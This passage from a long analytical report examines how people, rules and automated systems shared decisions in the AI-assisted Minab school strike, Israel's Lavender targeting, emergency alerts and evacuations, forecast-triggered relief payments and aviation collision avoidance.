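Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame. Even the full report may not show how much AI contributed. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

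### Speed, old data or an ignored rule

Old data is the simplest explanation for the Minab school strike. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if the database had listed a school there. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the list and thought AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. Software that compares satellite images could have detected the new walls, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also notes that the reporting doesn't show that an AI system chose the school by itself.

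But the armed forces knew their data was old. In July CNN reported that the targeting system attached warnings to records that needed rechecking. A senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could go on the strike list, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of the report. Commanders approved such sites anyway. Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

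Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming attack, which left less time to settle the targets. Staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the target-list work that had previously taken hours. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), analysts couldn't update every record in time, so they started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites largely unchecked. This order makes sense for finding targets, because a missile launcher, unlike a building, can move overnight. But a building's use can change, and some of these records were more than ten years old.

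On the available evidence, the bypassed check best explains why the error was not caught before the missile launch. Any large database will contain some outdated records, which is why the system had warnings. Commanders bypassed them under time pressure, but that pressure came from their own side's timetable, and the compound would still have been there a week later. The check was well worth the time it would have taken. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but leaving one site off the first day's list would not have delayed the other thousand strikes.

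The rule allowed a senior officer to approve a flagged site, so the commanders may have followed its wording while defeating its purpose, rather than ignoring it. It is unclear from the public accounts how many flagged sites they approved or whether they had to give reasons. A stricter rule could have kept any site with an old record off the list until an analyst had compared it with a recent image. That rule would have taken more of analysts' time and probably shortened the list, but it would have been harder to waive in a hurry.

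Confusion about what the software checked may also have contributed. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, some staff thought Maven was making a check that Palantir had not promised. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. The function has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work.

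### Fewer checks on civilian harm

Another group of people might have questioned the target. In 2022 the Pentagon set up a programme to reduce civilian harm, whose staff mapped where civilians were, assessed the risks to them and suggested safer ways to strike. Hegseth dismantled most of it in 2025. When he polled top commanders that year, all of them wanted to keep it, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. Press reports give these approximate staff numbers:

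| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | 200 | Fewer than 20 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 30 to 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1, with a few posts refilled later |

No one from the programme reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, but no rule required them. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error, according to the Los Angeles Times. The cuts also stopped updates to the no-strike list, which records hospitals, schools and other protected sites. A former official of the centre told the Associated Press that the list was already out of date before Hegseth took office.

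The Pentagon has replaced part of its civilian protection work with software. It cut protection staff, abandoned a database for recording civilian harm and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that personnel also use Maven itself to assess whether civilians are near a target. If Maven draws on the same outdated record to propose a target and to look for civilians nearby, the civilian check will repeat the targeting error.

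Changes to the rules on using force are harder to establish because the evidence comes from officials' descriptions, not published orders. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and widened the categories of permitted targets. Both changes extend pre-authorisation and let a force act faster without new technology, since lower-ranking officers can approve strikes and fewer cases have to go to a superior. The April 2026 revision of joint targeting, which raises the prospect of AI starting actions, also suggests a move towards more pre-authorisation.

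Some of this may be reversed. In August the Defense Department was considering partly restoring the civilian-harm programme. Senators have also proposed limits on military AI, but *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) finds important gaps in how those limits would protect civilians.

### Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza has produced a similar argument about whether hurried people or permissive rules were to blame. In April 2024 the magazine +972 described Lavender, a system that estimated how likely a person was to belong to an armed group. Its report relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," and described their own role as a stamp of approval. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify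 militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post, consider the account of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect". In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted, meaning Israel's rules of engagement. They mention this only in a footnote and do not examine the dispute further. Their view conflicts with the officer's testimony only if that officer's experience was typical.

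Both explanations could be partly right. According to +972, the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results, found that about 10% were wrong and approved the system for wide use anyway. If so, accepting that error rate was a codified rule, which determined how many wrong names reached the reviewers. At 10%, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 mistakes. Reviewers could remove some of them, but only if they had enough time and had evidence that the software had not already used.

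The error rate can also be much higher than average for some people on the list. Suppose the software was 99% accurate for 20,000 of the 37,000 names. For the overall error rate to be 10%, it would have to have misidentified about 21% of the other 17,000. A commander who accepted the 10% average would also have approved strikes on people with about a one-in-five chance of being the wrong target.

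A hundred analysts working 40 hours a week could have spent an hour on each name in a little over nine weeks, so the length of the list also did not make 20-second reviews unavoidable. If reviews really were that short, someone had decided to move faster or use fewer people.

The accepted error rate is therefore probably the more important cause, if +972 reported it correctly. As in the Minab case, outdated information could also have contributed, because a phone or a flat can pass from one person to another. Israel has not published the records needed to separate these causes, which would show how many names reviewers rejected and how many of those rejections were right.

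### Can people keep up?

The officers' statements about Lavender are the main wartime evidence in an essay by Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College. One copy is dated 9 September 2026, but they most likely wrote the essay between April 2024 and January 2025, so it was probably not a response to Minab. They quote Lavender's users, whose accounts appeared in April 2024, and treat Kathleen Hicks, who left office in January 2025, as the current deputy defence secretary.

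Hill and Gerras compare military staff to two workers in an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When they fall behind, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees an empty belt and orders it to run faster. In the same way, Hill and Gerras expect officers in a war fought at machine speed to fall behind, hide the problem and receive even more decisions. They describe three ways in which people might cope:

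- Bundling: an officer approves a group of recommendations at once, without knowing what each one contains. A person is still formally in the loop but is really only on it.
- Deference: the officer accepts what the machine recommends without carrying out the required checks.
- Altered settings: without permission, the officer changes what counts as urgent, how much information appears on the screen or which decisions the machine may make alone.

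In each case a person still appears to be in control. Hill and Gerras conclude that machines that kill without human approval are probably inevitable. They add that a machine designed to consider risks to people might even make more compassionate choices than a person who relies on one that isn't designed to do so.

The essay offers a plausible mechanism but does not measure how often people behave this way. It also assumes that nobody can slow the pace of decisions. That may be true when an enemy attacks with thousands of drones, but the commanders in Iran and Gaza largely set their own pace. About 42 reviewers working 12-hour shifts could have spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in one day. Real reviews need several specialists, which would require more people, but still a small number for a force that could carry out 1,000 strikes in a day.

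Talbert places the danger earlier in the process, when software removes alternatives before a commander sees them. More time for final approval would not help, because the commander would spend it looking at the one target on the screen. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require systems to show competing explanations, other possible targets and the uncertainty in their output, even if this takes longer.

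He would add delays only where a decision cannot be undone. Where there are enough people, the analyst who finds a target should not be the person who authorises the attack. The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, so that the score does not influence it. Before a strike, the person in charge should state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now. Questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, because people will tend to agree if objecting takes five clicks and agreeing takes one.

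Talbert accepts that these measures require more staff and time, and that people under pressure may evade them or treat them as a formality. Hill and Gerras would expect people to do so. Talbert disagrees with them mainly about whether an institution can make people use a pause properly, and neither essay tests this. Exercises with planted errors, like those that could test a five-second pause, would help settle the question.

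The Minab strike only partly fits each argument. The analyst's note about the school never reached the people choosing targets, which resembles Talbert's filtering, but the cause was disconnected databases, not an AI model. The warning about old data did reach commanders, who overrode it under pressure, much as Hill and Gerras would predict. Talbert's one-sentence rule might have helped if the sentence had to include the date of the evidence. An officer would find it harder to approve a strike after writing that the site had been a naval base ten years earlier.

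People also misjudge targets without software. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos recalls a battle in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his Rangers to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have detected contradictions between the reports, but he still wants a person to decide in close ground combat, where civilians and enemies are hard to tell apart. He immediately told his commander that the decision had been his, which no officer has publicly done for Minab.

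### Approving a target and checking it

On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a hearing of the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Authenticating a target means confirming that the evidence for it is genuine and up to date, which takes more than agreeing to a recommendation. Several people could have approved the Minab strike without any of them authenticating the target.

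Joseph Chapa, an ethics researcher who testified, has said that forces adopt these systems to make decisions faster but then have to slow down to check the results. He wants them to train personnel in the limits of AI and set common standards for verifying its output, according to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article.

The same summary describes a late check that may have prevented a much larger conflict. In September CNN reported that intelligence produced with AI had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The mistake came to light only after US forces had moved to make the ship accept an inspection. One source said the incident had nearly started a war. Because the planned response was an inspection, there was time to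 discover the error before anyone fired.

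## Emergency warnings, evacuations and relief payments

Civil officials should often act on weaker evidence than soldiers. Military planners who doubt a target can usually leave it off the list for a day, but a flood or fire keeps coming while officials decide. Often they are only deciding whether to send a message to people's phones, and a false warning does far less harm than a mistaken strike. But in several recent disasters they warned people too late, and official inquiries have examined why.

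### Hawaii's uncorrected alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency told residents across the state by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was coming. There was no missile. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, gave this timeline to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone and broadcasting companies:

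| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | A supervisor starts a drill by playing a recording to three warning officers. It begins and ends with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also includes "this is not a drill". |
| 8:07 | One officer selects the template for a real alert and sends it. |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false. |
| 8:12 | The agency stops further transmission, but this neither recalls the alert nor sends an all-clear. |
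| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter. |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a correction through the alert system. |
| 8:30 | They telephone the federal emergency agency, FEMA, and agree on the type of message in 45 seconds. |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones and broadcasters. |

The director of Hawaii's emergency management agency knew the missile alert was false within two minutes, but the agency took another 36 minutes to correct it on the same channels. Staff had spent months refining a checklist for the missile drill, but McGinnis (2018) testified in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that it had no step for telling the public that an alert was false. The agency had a written rule for raising an alarm quickly but none for withdrawing one, so staff had to meet to decide what kind of message to send. Before the agency sent that correction, Tulsi Gabbard, a member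 of Congress, checked with the National Guard and tweeted at 8:19 that the alarm was false, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting*.

The officer who sent the alert later wrote that they had believed the threat was real. The FCC could not test this claim because the officer refused to be interviewed. The other officers on duty had understood that it was a drill, so McGinnis concluded that requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped the alert. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so waiting half a minute for approval would have used little of that time.

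Phone companies and most broadcasters passed the mistaken alert on within seconds, and the system gives them no discretion to question a message. The only other safeguard was a prompt for the officer to confirm, but the software showed the same prompt for tests and real alerts. Hawaii has since required two officers to validate every alert and test, and it has prepared a correction for any future false alert.

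### Valencia's committee

On 29 October 2024, floods killed 230 people in and around the Spanish city of Valencia. Spain's weather agency issued a red alert for the storm at 07:36, according to Particle News' *Judge Says Late Cecopi Cost Lives*. At 15:00, officials called a meeting of the regional emergency committee, Cecopi, for 17:00. The phone alert went out at 20:11, more than twelve hours after the red alert, when most of the victims had already drowned.

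Witnesses disagree about what happened next. Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, told the investigating judge that he had proposed a phone alert at 17:15 and again at 17:38. Ara's *A senior Emergency Services official claims that Salomé Pradas and the Fire* (2025) reports his claim that the provincial fire chief and Pradas, the regional minister responsible, held it back. Pradas denies causing a delay, and Ara reported that one of her advisers blamed a long argument between Suárez and the fire chief. All of them have an interest in how the judge assigns responsibility.

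The technician who validated the alert first heard about it at 18:36, as the Poio ravine was starting to overflow. Regional staff had received a warning about the ravine but did not pass it to the committee, according to Ara's *The technician who validated the DANA alert states that it had been*. An official in Madrid telephoned to ask why Valencia wasn't sending an alert (Diari València's *Head of Civil Protection Confirms Central Government Requested Es-Alert for DANA*).

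The decision on when to alert the public had no threshold. In the testimony, officials argue about whether and how to send the message rather than comparing a river reading with an agreed limit. The morning's red alert would have been a poor trigger by itself because it covered a wide area and came many hours before the flood. A threshold for the flow in the ravine would have been more precise. If it had triggered the alert at 18:36, people would have had 95 more minutes of warning.

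Ara's *Who's who at Cecopio* reports that the judge considers the alert wrong as well as late, because it told people to avoid travelling, while many victims died on the ground floors of their homes or in their garages. A message written in advance could have told them to go upstairs. The judge also found that the torrents had made it unfeasible for fire engines to reach people who were drowning (The Olive Press (2025)), so rescue could not make up for the missing warning.

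### A night on the Guadalupe River

The local response to the Texas floods of 4 July 2025 was late, even though the first phone warning was early. The floods killed at least 135 people, 117 of them in Kerr County. The times below come mainly from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026).

| Time | Event |
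|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | The National Weather Service sends a flash flood warning to phones in part of the county, including the village of Hunt. |
| About 3:00 | The river at Hunt reaches flood level, 10 feet. |
| 3:33 | Forecasters issue a river flood warning for the town of Kerrville, a type that does not go to phones. |
| 3:39 to 3:43 | They telephone the county's emergency coordinator once and the sheriff's office three times, without success. |
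| 4:03 | They declare a flash flood emergency near Hunt and send it to phones. |
| 5:01 | The county sends its own phone alert. |
| 5:10 | The river gauge at Hunt gives its last reading, 37.5 feet. |
| 5:34 | A second flash flood emergency goes to phones and covers the river down to Kerrville. |
| 6:19 | Forecasters reach the emergency coordinator. |

The warning at 1:14 gave Hunt an estimated 106 minutes' notice, compared with the Weather Service's goal of 65. This was possible because the local forecasting office had a rule of labeling all its flash flood warnings "considerable" or "catastrophic", since the lowest level does not reach phones. Forecasters didn't have to debate in the middle of the night whether this storm deserved a phone alert. But phones will also sound for more floods that turn out to be minor, and some people may switch off the alerts.

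Kerrville, further downstream, had only 26 minutes of warning. At 3:33, forecasters had predicted moderate flooding there, but the alert system does not send river flood warnings to phones. Two hours passed before they issued a type of warning that it does send. The people who configured the system had excluded river flood warnings long before the storm because they were planning for ordinary floods, which rise slowly.

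The county had nobody to act on the warnings. The head of emergency management, the emergency coordinator and the sheriff were all asleep, according to testimony reported by The Texas Tribune (2025). A dispatcher asked for the county's phone alert more than 40 minutes before it went out, according to a news report reposted by the Archive of Political Emails. No rule gave anyone who was awake the authority to send it. Authorising the dispatcher in advance would have cost nothing, unlike building a better early warning system. The river authority had applied for grants to build one and later changed its plans, its manager told legislators at a hearing covered by The Texas Tribune (2025).

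The people who receive a warning also have to act on it. At Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp upstream of Hunt, 27 campers and counsellors died. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) concludes that the camp had no written emergency plan that met state requirements and did not evacuate in time despite ample opportunity. The committees say that laws passed in 2025 corrected every deficiency except counsellors' inability to reach the camp's owners during the flood, which legislators have promised to address in the session that begins in January 2027 (The Texas Tribune (2026)).

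### Two kinds of error in Los Angeles

The Eaton fire started above Altadena, near Los Angeles, shortly after 6 p.m. on 7 January 2025. East Altadena received evacuation orders within about an hour and a half. Residents and crews were reporting fire in west Altadena before 11 p.m., but the evacuation order there did not come until about 3:25 a.m., the Los Angeles Times reported later that month. Nearly all of the people the fire killed died in west Altadena.

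The McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), commissioned by Los Angeles County, blamed outdated policies and a lack of resources for the delayed warnings, according to the Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). ABC7's *After-action report on LA County January wildfires finds 'series of weaknesses'* notes that the review did not fully explain the hours lost in west Altadena. Someone needed clear responsibility for deciding when to evacuate the next neighbourhood, and a clear threshold for doing so before flames reached it. The review found that no agency had clear responsibility for telling residents to prepare for extreme weather, according to Fox 11's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*.

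Two days after the Eaton fire began, the county made the opposite mistake and sent an evacuation warning meant for one area to phones far outside it. A lower threshold for sending alerts would have helped west Altadena but would not have prevented this error. The county also needed a reliable way to choose who received each alert.

### Warnings in the seconds before an earthquake

During a flood, an official has time to follow a clear rule. An earthquake warning must go out too quickly for that, so an automated system sends it directly to the public. The system detects an earthquake that has already begun, rather than predicting one, and its message travels faster than the shaking.

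An earthquake produces two main kinds of wave underground. The first, the P wave, moves at about 6 kilometres a second and does little damage. The stronger S wave follows at about 3.5 kilometres a second. Sensors near the source pick up the P wave, and software estimates the location, the magnitude and how strongly each area will shake. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system sends an alert by radio or phone network, which reaches a distant city well before the S wave does.

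People closest to an earthquake would benefit most from a warning but are the least likely to get one. When an earthquake struck Nevada on 9 December 2024, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) warning system for the West Coast, issued its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, according to ShakeAlert (2024). By then the S wave had travelled about 57 kilometres. Carson City, 63 kilometres from the source, had less than two seconds of warning, before allowing for delivery to phones. A city 300 kilometres away would have had more than a minute, but the shaking there was much weaker.

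Waiting for more evidence lowers the risk of a false earthquake warning but enlarges the area that gets no warning. Suppose the software needs confirmation from a sensor 30 kilometres further out. The P wave takes five seconds to get there, and in that time the S wave advances another 17.5 kilometres, reaching everyone in that band before a warning can be sent.

*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning* (2018), by Sarah Minson and colleagues at the USGS, examines how the choice of alert threshold affects warning time. A large earthquake takes time to grow, and nobody can tell from its first seconds how large it will become. People who want alerts only for violent shaking must therefore wait until the earthquake is already big, and the alert often comes too late to be useful. People who accept alerts for light shaking get more time but will often take cover unnecessarily. That tradeoff is reasonable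 for someone who only has to get under a table, but less attractive for a factory that would have to stop its production line.

The public may also want alerts for earthquakes that do no harm. When two large earthquakes struck near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, an alert app in Los Angeles sent no warning because the predicted shaking in the city was below its threshold. Residents complained, and the city lowered the threshold.

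### Japan's misses and false alarms

Japan has the longest experience of nationwide public earthquake warnings. Since October 2007, its Meteorological Agency has issued them when its software predicts shaking of at least "5 lower" on the Japanese intensity scale, enough to frighten most people and knock objects off shelves. In the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011, the agency sent a warning 8.6 seconds after the first sensor detected the quake. Mitsuyuki Hoshiba and colleagues at the agency reported that year that people in the worst-hit region had received the warning at least 15 seconds before the S wave arrived.

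Tokyo and the surrounding region received no public warning of the same earthquake, although the shaking there was strong enough to justify one. The software had underestimated the earthquake because its fault was still breaking. In the following weeks, the software also mistook aftershocks in different places for single large earthquakes and warned people who then felt little or nothing.

In August 2013 noise from a seabed sensor coincided with a tiny earthquake near Osaka. The Japan Meteorological Agency's software calculated a magnitude of 7.8 and sent a warning to much of the country. The agency has since improved how the software separates simultaneous earthquakes. In 2018 it added a second method, which predicts shaking directly from nearby sensors' measurements without using the magnitude. This method is better suited to very large earthquakes, but it gives less notice because strong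 shaking must first reach somewhere nearby.

Japan's railways show why an automated reaction can be worth these errors. A train stopped by a false alarm can start again. During the 2011 earthquake, the bullet-train network's own sensors cut the power and started the emergency brakes on trains in the affected region, and none of the trains carrying passengers derailed.

### The earthquake that did not happen

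Shortly after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, but no earthquake had occurred. *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* (Fang, 2025) reports that the alert reached phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away, and that the USGS cancelled it several minutes later. Fox Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* puts the delay at roughly an hour. The two accounts may refer to different steps, such as withdrawing the alert and announcing the error.

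The USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. Five sensors near the California border appeared to have detected an earthquake. Three had sent false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. The fourth was broken, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards did not recognise the pattern.

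Three of the five sensors shared one fault, so the five were weaker evidence than they seemed, much like the command posts that all displayed NORAD's test data in 1979. Under a rule that counted separate communications links as well as sensors, the five sensors would have counted as only three sources. That might have been too few for an alert, though a stricter rule could also delay a real warning in rural areas with few links.

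Members of Congress then wrote to the USGS asking it to explain its criteria for sending alerts (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). Because ShakeAlert has written criteria, engineers can find the readings that met them and change the software. The judge in Valencia has to work out how the equivalent decision was made from the memories of people who blame each other.

### Money before the flood

Aid agencies usually raise money after a disaster, when photographs of it reach donors. With forecast-based relief, which many agencies call anticipatory action, they agree beforehand which forecast will trigger payments, who will receive the money and where it will come from.

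In 2020, the United Nations used flood forecasts to decide when to send cash to households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes two triggers. The first started preparations when a forecast gave a better than 50% chance that the river would exceed a one-in-five-year flow for three days running. It fired on 4 July, and staff began telephoning households to check their details. The second released the cash when the five-day forecast put the river 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. It fired on 11 July. Payments began on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak, and more than half of the households received theirs that day. After the previous year's flood, similar payments had arrived 100 days after the peak.

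Each of 23,434 households received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food. Pople and colleagues compared recipients with neighbours on the same lists who had not been paid because they had no working account with bKash, the mobile-money company that handled the payments. They surveyed about 9,000 households by telephone ten to twelve weeks later and 1,537 after five months.

In the later survey, 29% of the households that had received no money recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without eating during the flood. Recipients were 62% less likely to report this, which implies a rate of about 11%. Other effects were smaller:

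| Outcome | Without the payment | Change with the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Moved livestock to safety before the flood | 17% | 3.9 points higher |
| Took any action to prepare | 53% | 5.7 points higher |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey, after three months | 80% | 4 points higher |
| Life satisfaction out of 10, after three months | 2.03 | 0.38 higher |

The direction of the hunger result is more reliable than its size. People were recalling a terrible period from five months earlier, and those who had been paid may have remembered it differently. Earlier versions of the study gave lower figures, 36% in Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) and 52% in a summary by Oxford's Centre for the Study of African Economies.

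The payments were not randomly assigned. Households with working accounts were slightly better educated, and they may also have differed in income or savings, which the researchers could not check. Education is unlikely to explain the results for meals and life satisfaction, because those results were similar among people with no schooling.

The study also cannot show how much of the benefit came from timing, because it compared early cash with no cash rather than with the same cash after the flood. Receiving the money a day earlier seemed to help slightly with children's meals and life satisfaction, but neither result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The payment may also have worked partly as a warning, since only 60% of the households that did not receive it said they had been warned.

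The trigger was automatic, but staff still had to reach 38,000 households by telephone. Using a single payment company to save time excluded thousands of people who were just as poor as those who were paid. A false trigger would have done little harm, because the money would still have gone to families who spent most of it on food.

### The wrong maize in Malawi

The trigger for Malawi's drought insurance rested on an outdated assumption. For the 2015/16 season, the government bought a policy from African Risk Capacity, an insurer set up by African states. The premium was $4.7 million, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance 'too little, too late' for Malawi drought, report finds*. Payment depended on a model and required no field inspections. The model used satellite rainfall estimates to calculate whether maize was getting enough water at each stage of growth, then estimated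 how many people the drought would affect. If that number was high enough, the insurer would pay.

Malawi declared a national emergency in April 2016 after the rains failed. Some 6.7 million people were short of food, according to ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience*. The country's drought insurance policy paid nothing because its model showed that few people were affected.

The rainfall data were correct, but the model assumed that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen, when many had switched to a 90-day variety (African Risk Capacity, 2016). The timing of the rain suited the slower crop but ruined the faster one. Insurers use the term "basis risk" for the gap between what an index measures and what people lose. In this case, the gap was so large that the model showed a tolerable season during a national emergency.

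Officials noticed the error because the government's own count of hungry people was far higher. After researchers surveyed households, the insurer corrected the crop assumption and issued an amended policy. In November, seven months after the declaration of emergency, it announced a payment of about $8.1 million, or about $1.20 for each person short of food. The insurer still had to approve the government's plan for spending the money before paying it.

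African Risk Capacity said that the model's underlying engine was sound and the crop data were at fault. ActionAid blamed the data, the model and the process, and argued that the insurance had failed to provide the promised prompt help. VOA reported that the insurer rejected ActionAid's findings. Whether the fault lay in the model or the crop data would have made little difference to a farmer. By 2021, Malawi's model used both 120-day and 100-day maize, according to African Risk Capacity (2021).

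The insurer used its discretion to rescue the policy, but it acted slowly and could have chosen not to act. A better contract could have specified what would happen if the government's count differed widely from the model's, for instance a survey within four weeks and a partial payment in the meantime. It could also have required someone to ask a sample of farmers each season what they had planted.

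### When the plan runs out

Disaster researchers have long found that plans fail in ways their writers did not foresee and that people on the spot improvise. In *American Dunkirk* (2016), James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf describe how ferries, tugs and private boats evacuated hundreds of thousands of people from Lower Manhattan on 11 September 2001. Nobody had planned a water evacuation on that scale. Crews who knew the harbour started it themselves, and the Coast Guard then called for more boats and helped organise them.

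The attack also destroyed the city's emergency operations centre. Staff set up a replacement within days at a pier on the Hudson River, where the city had been about to hold an exercise. The written plan for the old building was no use, but staff benefited from having practised together, knowing which agencies they needed in the room and having a suitable site already half prepared.

Improvisation is harder when people do not understand or trust what a colleague is doing. Karl Weick's *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) re-examined a wildfire at Mann Gulch, Montana, that killed 13 firefighters in 1949. As the flames approached, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire in the grass ahead and called to his crew to join him in its ashes, where nothing was left to burn. He had only seconds to explain the idea to men who hardly knew him and had never seen it done, and they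 ran past. Dodge survived by lying in the ashes, and two of the crew survived by reaching a gap in the rocks.

A plan that leaves the essential choice open can be worse than improvisation. At Okawa Elementary School in Japan, 74 of 108 pupils died in the tsunami of March 2011. The school's manual told staff to evacuate to vacant land or a park, without naming one. Teachers kept the children in the playground for most of the 50 minutes before the wave arrived while discussing where to go, although there was a hill behind the school. The staff had time and discretion, but no one had chosen a specific site beforehand, which could easily have been done in the previous year.

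The Texas forecasters are a more recent example of people adapting. That branch of the river had no gauge upstream of Hunt, and nobody at the county answered the telephone in time to describe conditions there. The forecasters used radar and rain measurements to declare an emergency at 4:03 a.m. without the local confirmation they wanted. A rule requiring a report from the ground would have delayed the declaration.

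These cases don't show how often improvisation works, because ideas that failed may have left no witnesses.

### Where a trigger does better

A fixed trigger is most likely to work better than an official's judgement when a measurement closely tracks the danger, waiting does a lot of harm and a false alarm does little. The Jamuna River flood payments met all three conditions. The forecasts were accurate, and the payments did some good even without a flood. Earthquake alerts meet the last two conditions, and meet the first well enough for most earthquakes. The drought policy did not meet the first, because rainfall no longer tracked the harvest as the model assumed.

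A trigger also helps when the official may be asleep, away or afraid of being blamed for a false alarm. An official who orders an unnecessary evacuation will face angry residents, while the harm from waiting is uncertain until it happens. If officials agree beforehand on the river level that requires evacuation, nobody has to take that personal risk when the river rises.

An official's judgement is better than an automatic trigger when the measurement is missing or the case is new. Officials can also use information that no sensor provides, such as a caller's report of water in the street. They can do this without the power to delay every warning. A rule could let the duty officer send an alert before the trigger is reached, and require a named person to record a reason for stopping an alert.

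Failure to reach an official can also serve as a trigger. Suppose Kerr County had authorised its dispatchers to send the phone alert if forecasters could not reach the coordinator within ten minutes. The first failed call was at 3:39, so the alert could have gone out at 3:49, 72 minutes earlier than it did. The river at Hunt was already in flood at 3:49, but it kept rising for more than an hour.

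Like the air-defence inquiries, these reviews cover only failures, so they cannot show how many unnecessary alerts such rules would produce. The Weather Service issues more than 4,000 flash flood warnings a year, and most would cause no harm if a local official slept through them. Counties could get a better estimate by applying a proposed trigger to past river and rainfall records and counting how often it would have woken people unnecessarily and how many real floods it would have missed.

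## Automatic safeguards in aviation, reactors, markets and computer networks

A county that has one dangerous flood in a decade gets little chance to learn how well its trigger works. Airlines, nuclear plants, stock exchanges and network security teams have had more practice, because they have used automatic safeguards for decades. Accidents have often forced them to rewrite their rules on when a person may override the safeguards.

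### Conflicting orders over Lake Constance

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude, and calculates how soon the aircraft will be at their closest. Above 20,000 feet, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before that point. The pilots should then look for the other aircraft but not change course, because the display is too imprecise to steer by. With 35 seconds left, TCAS orders a climb or a descent. If both aircraft have the system, the two computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

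After a collision-avoidance alert, pilots should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, without asking the controller first. The system makes the decision and a person carries it out, which reverses the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement. If both crews obey, their aircraft will be about 1,500 feet apart vertically after half a minute. If one crew goes the wrong way, the aircraft may stay at the same height until they collide.

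On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
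| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew tell the controller that they are following a TCAS order. |
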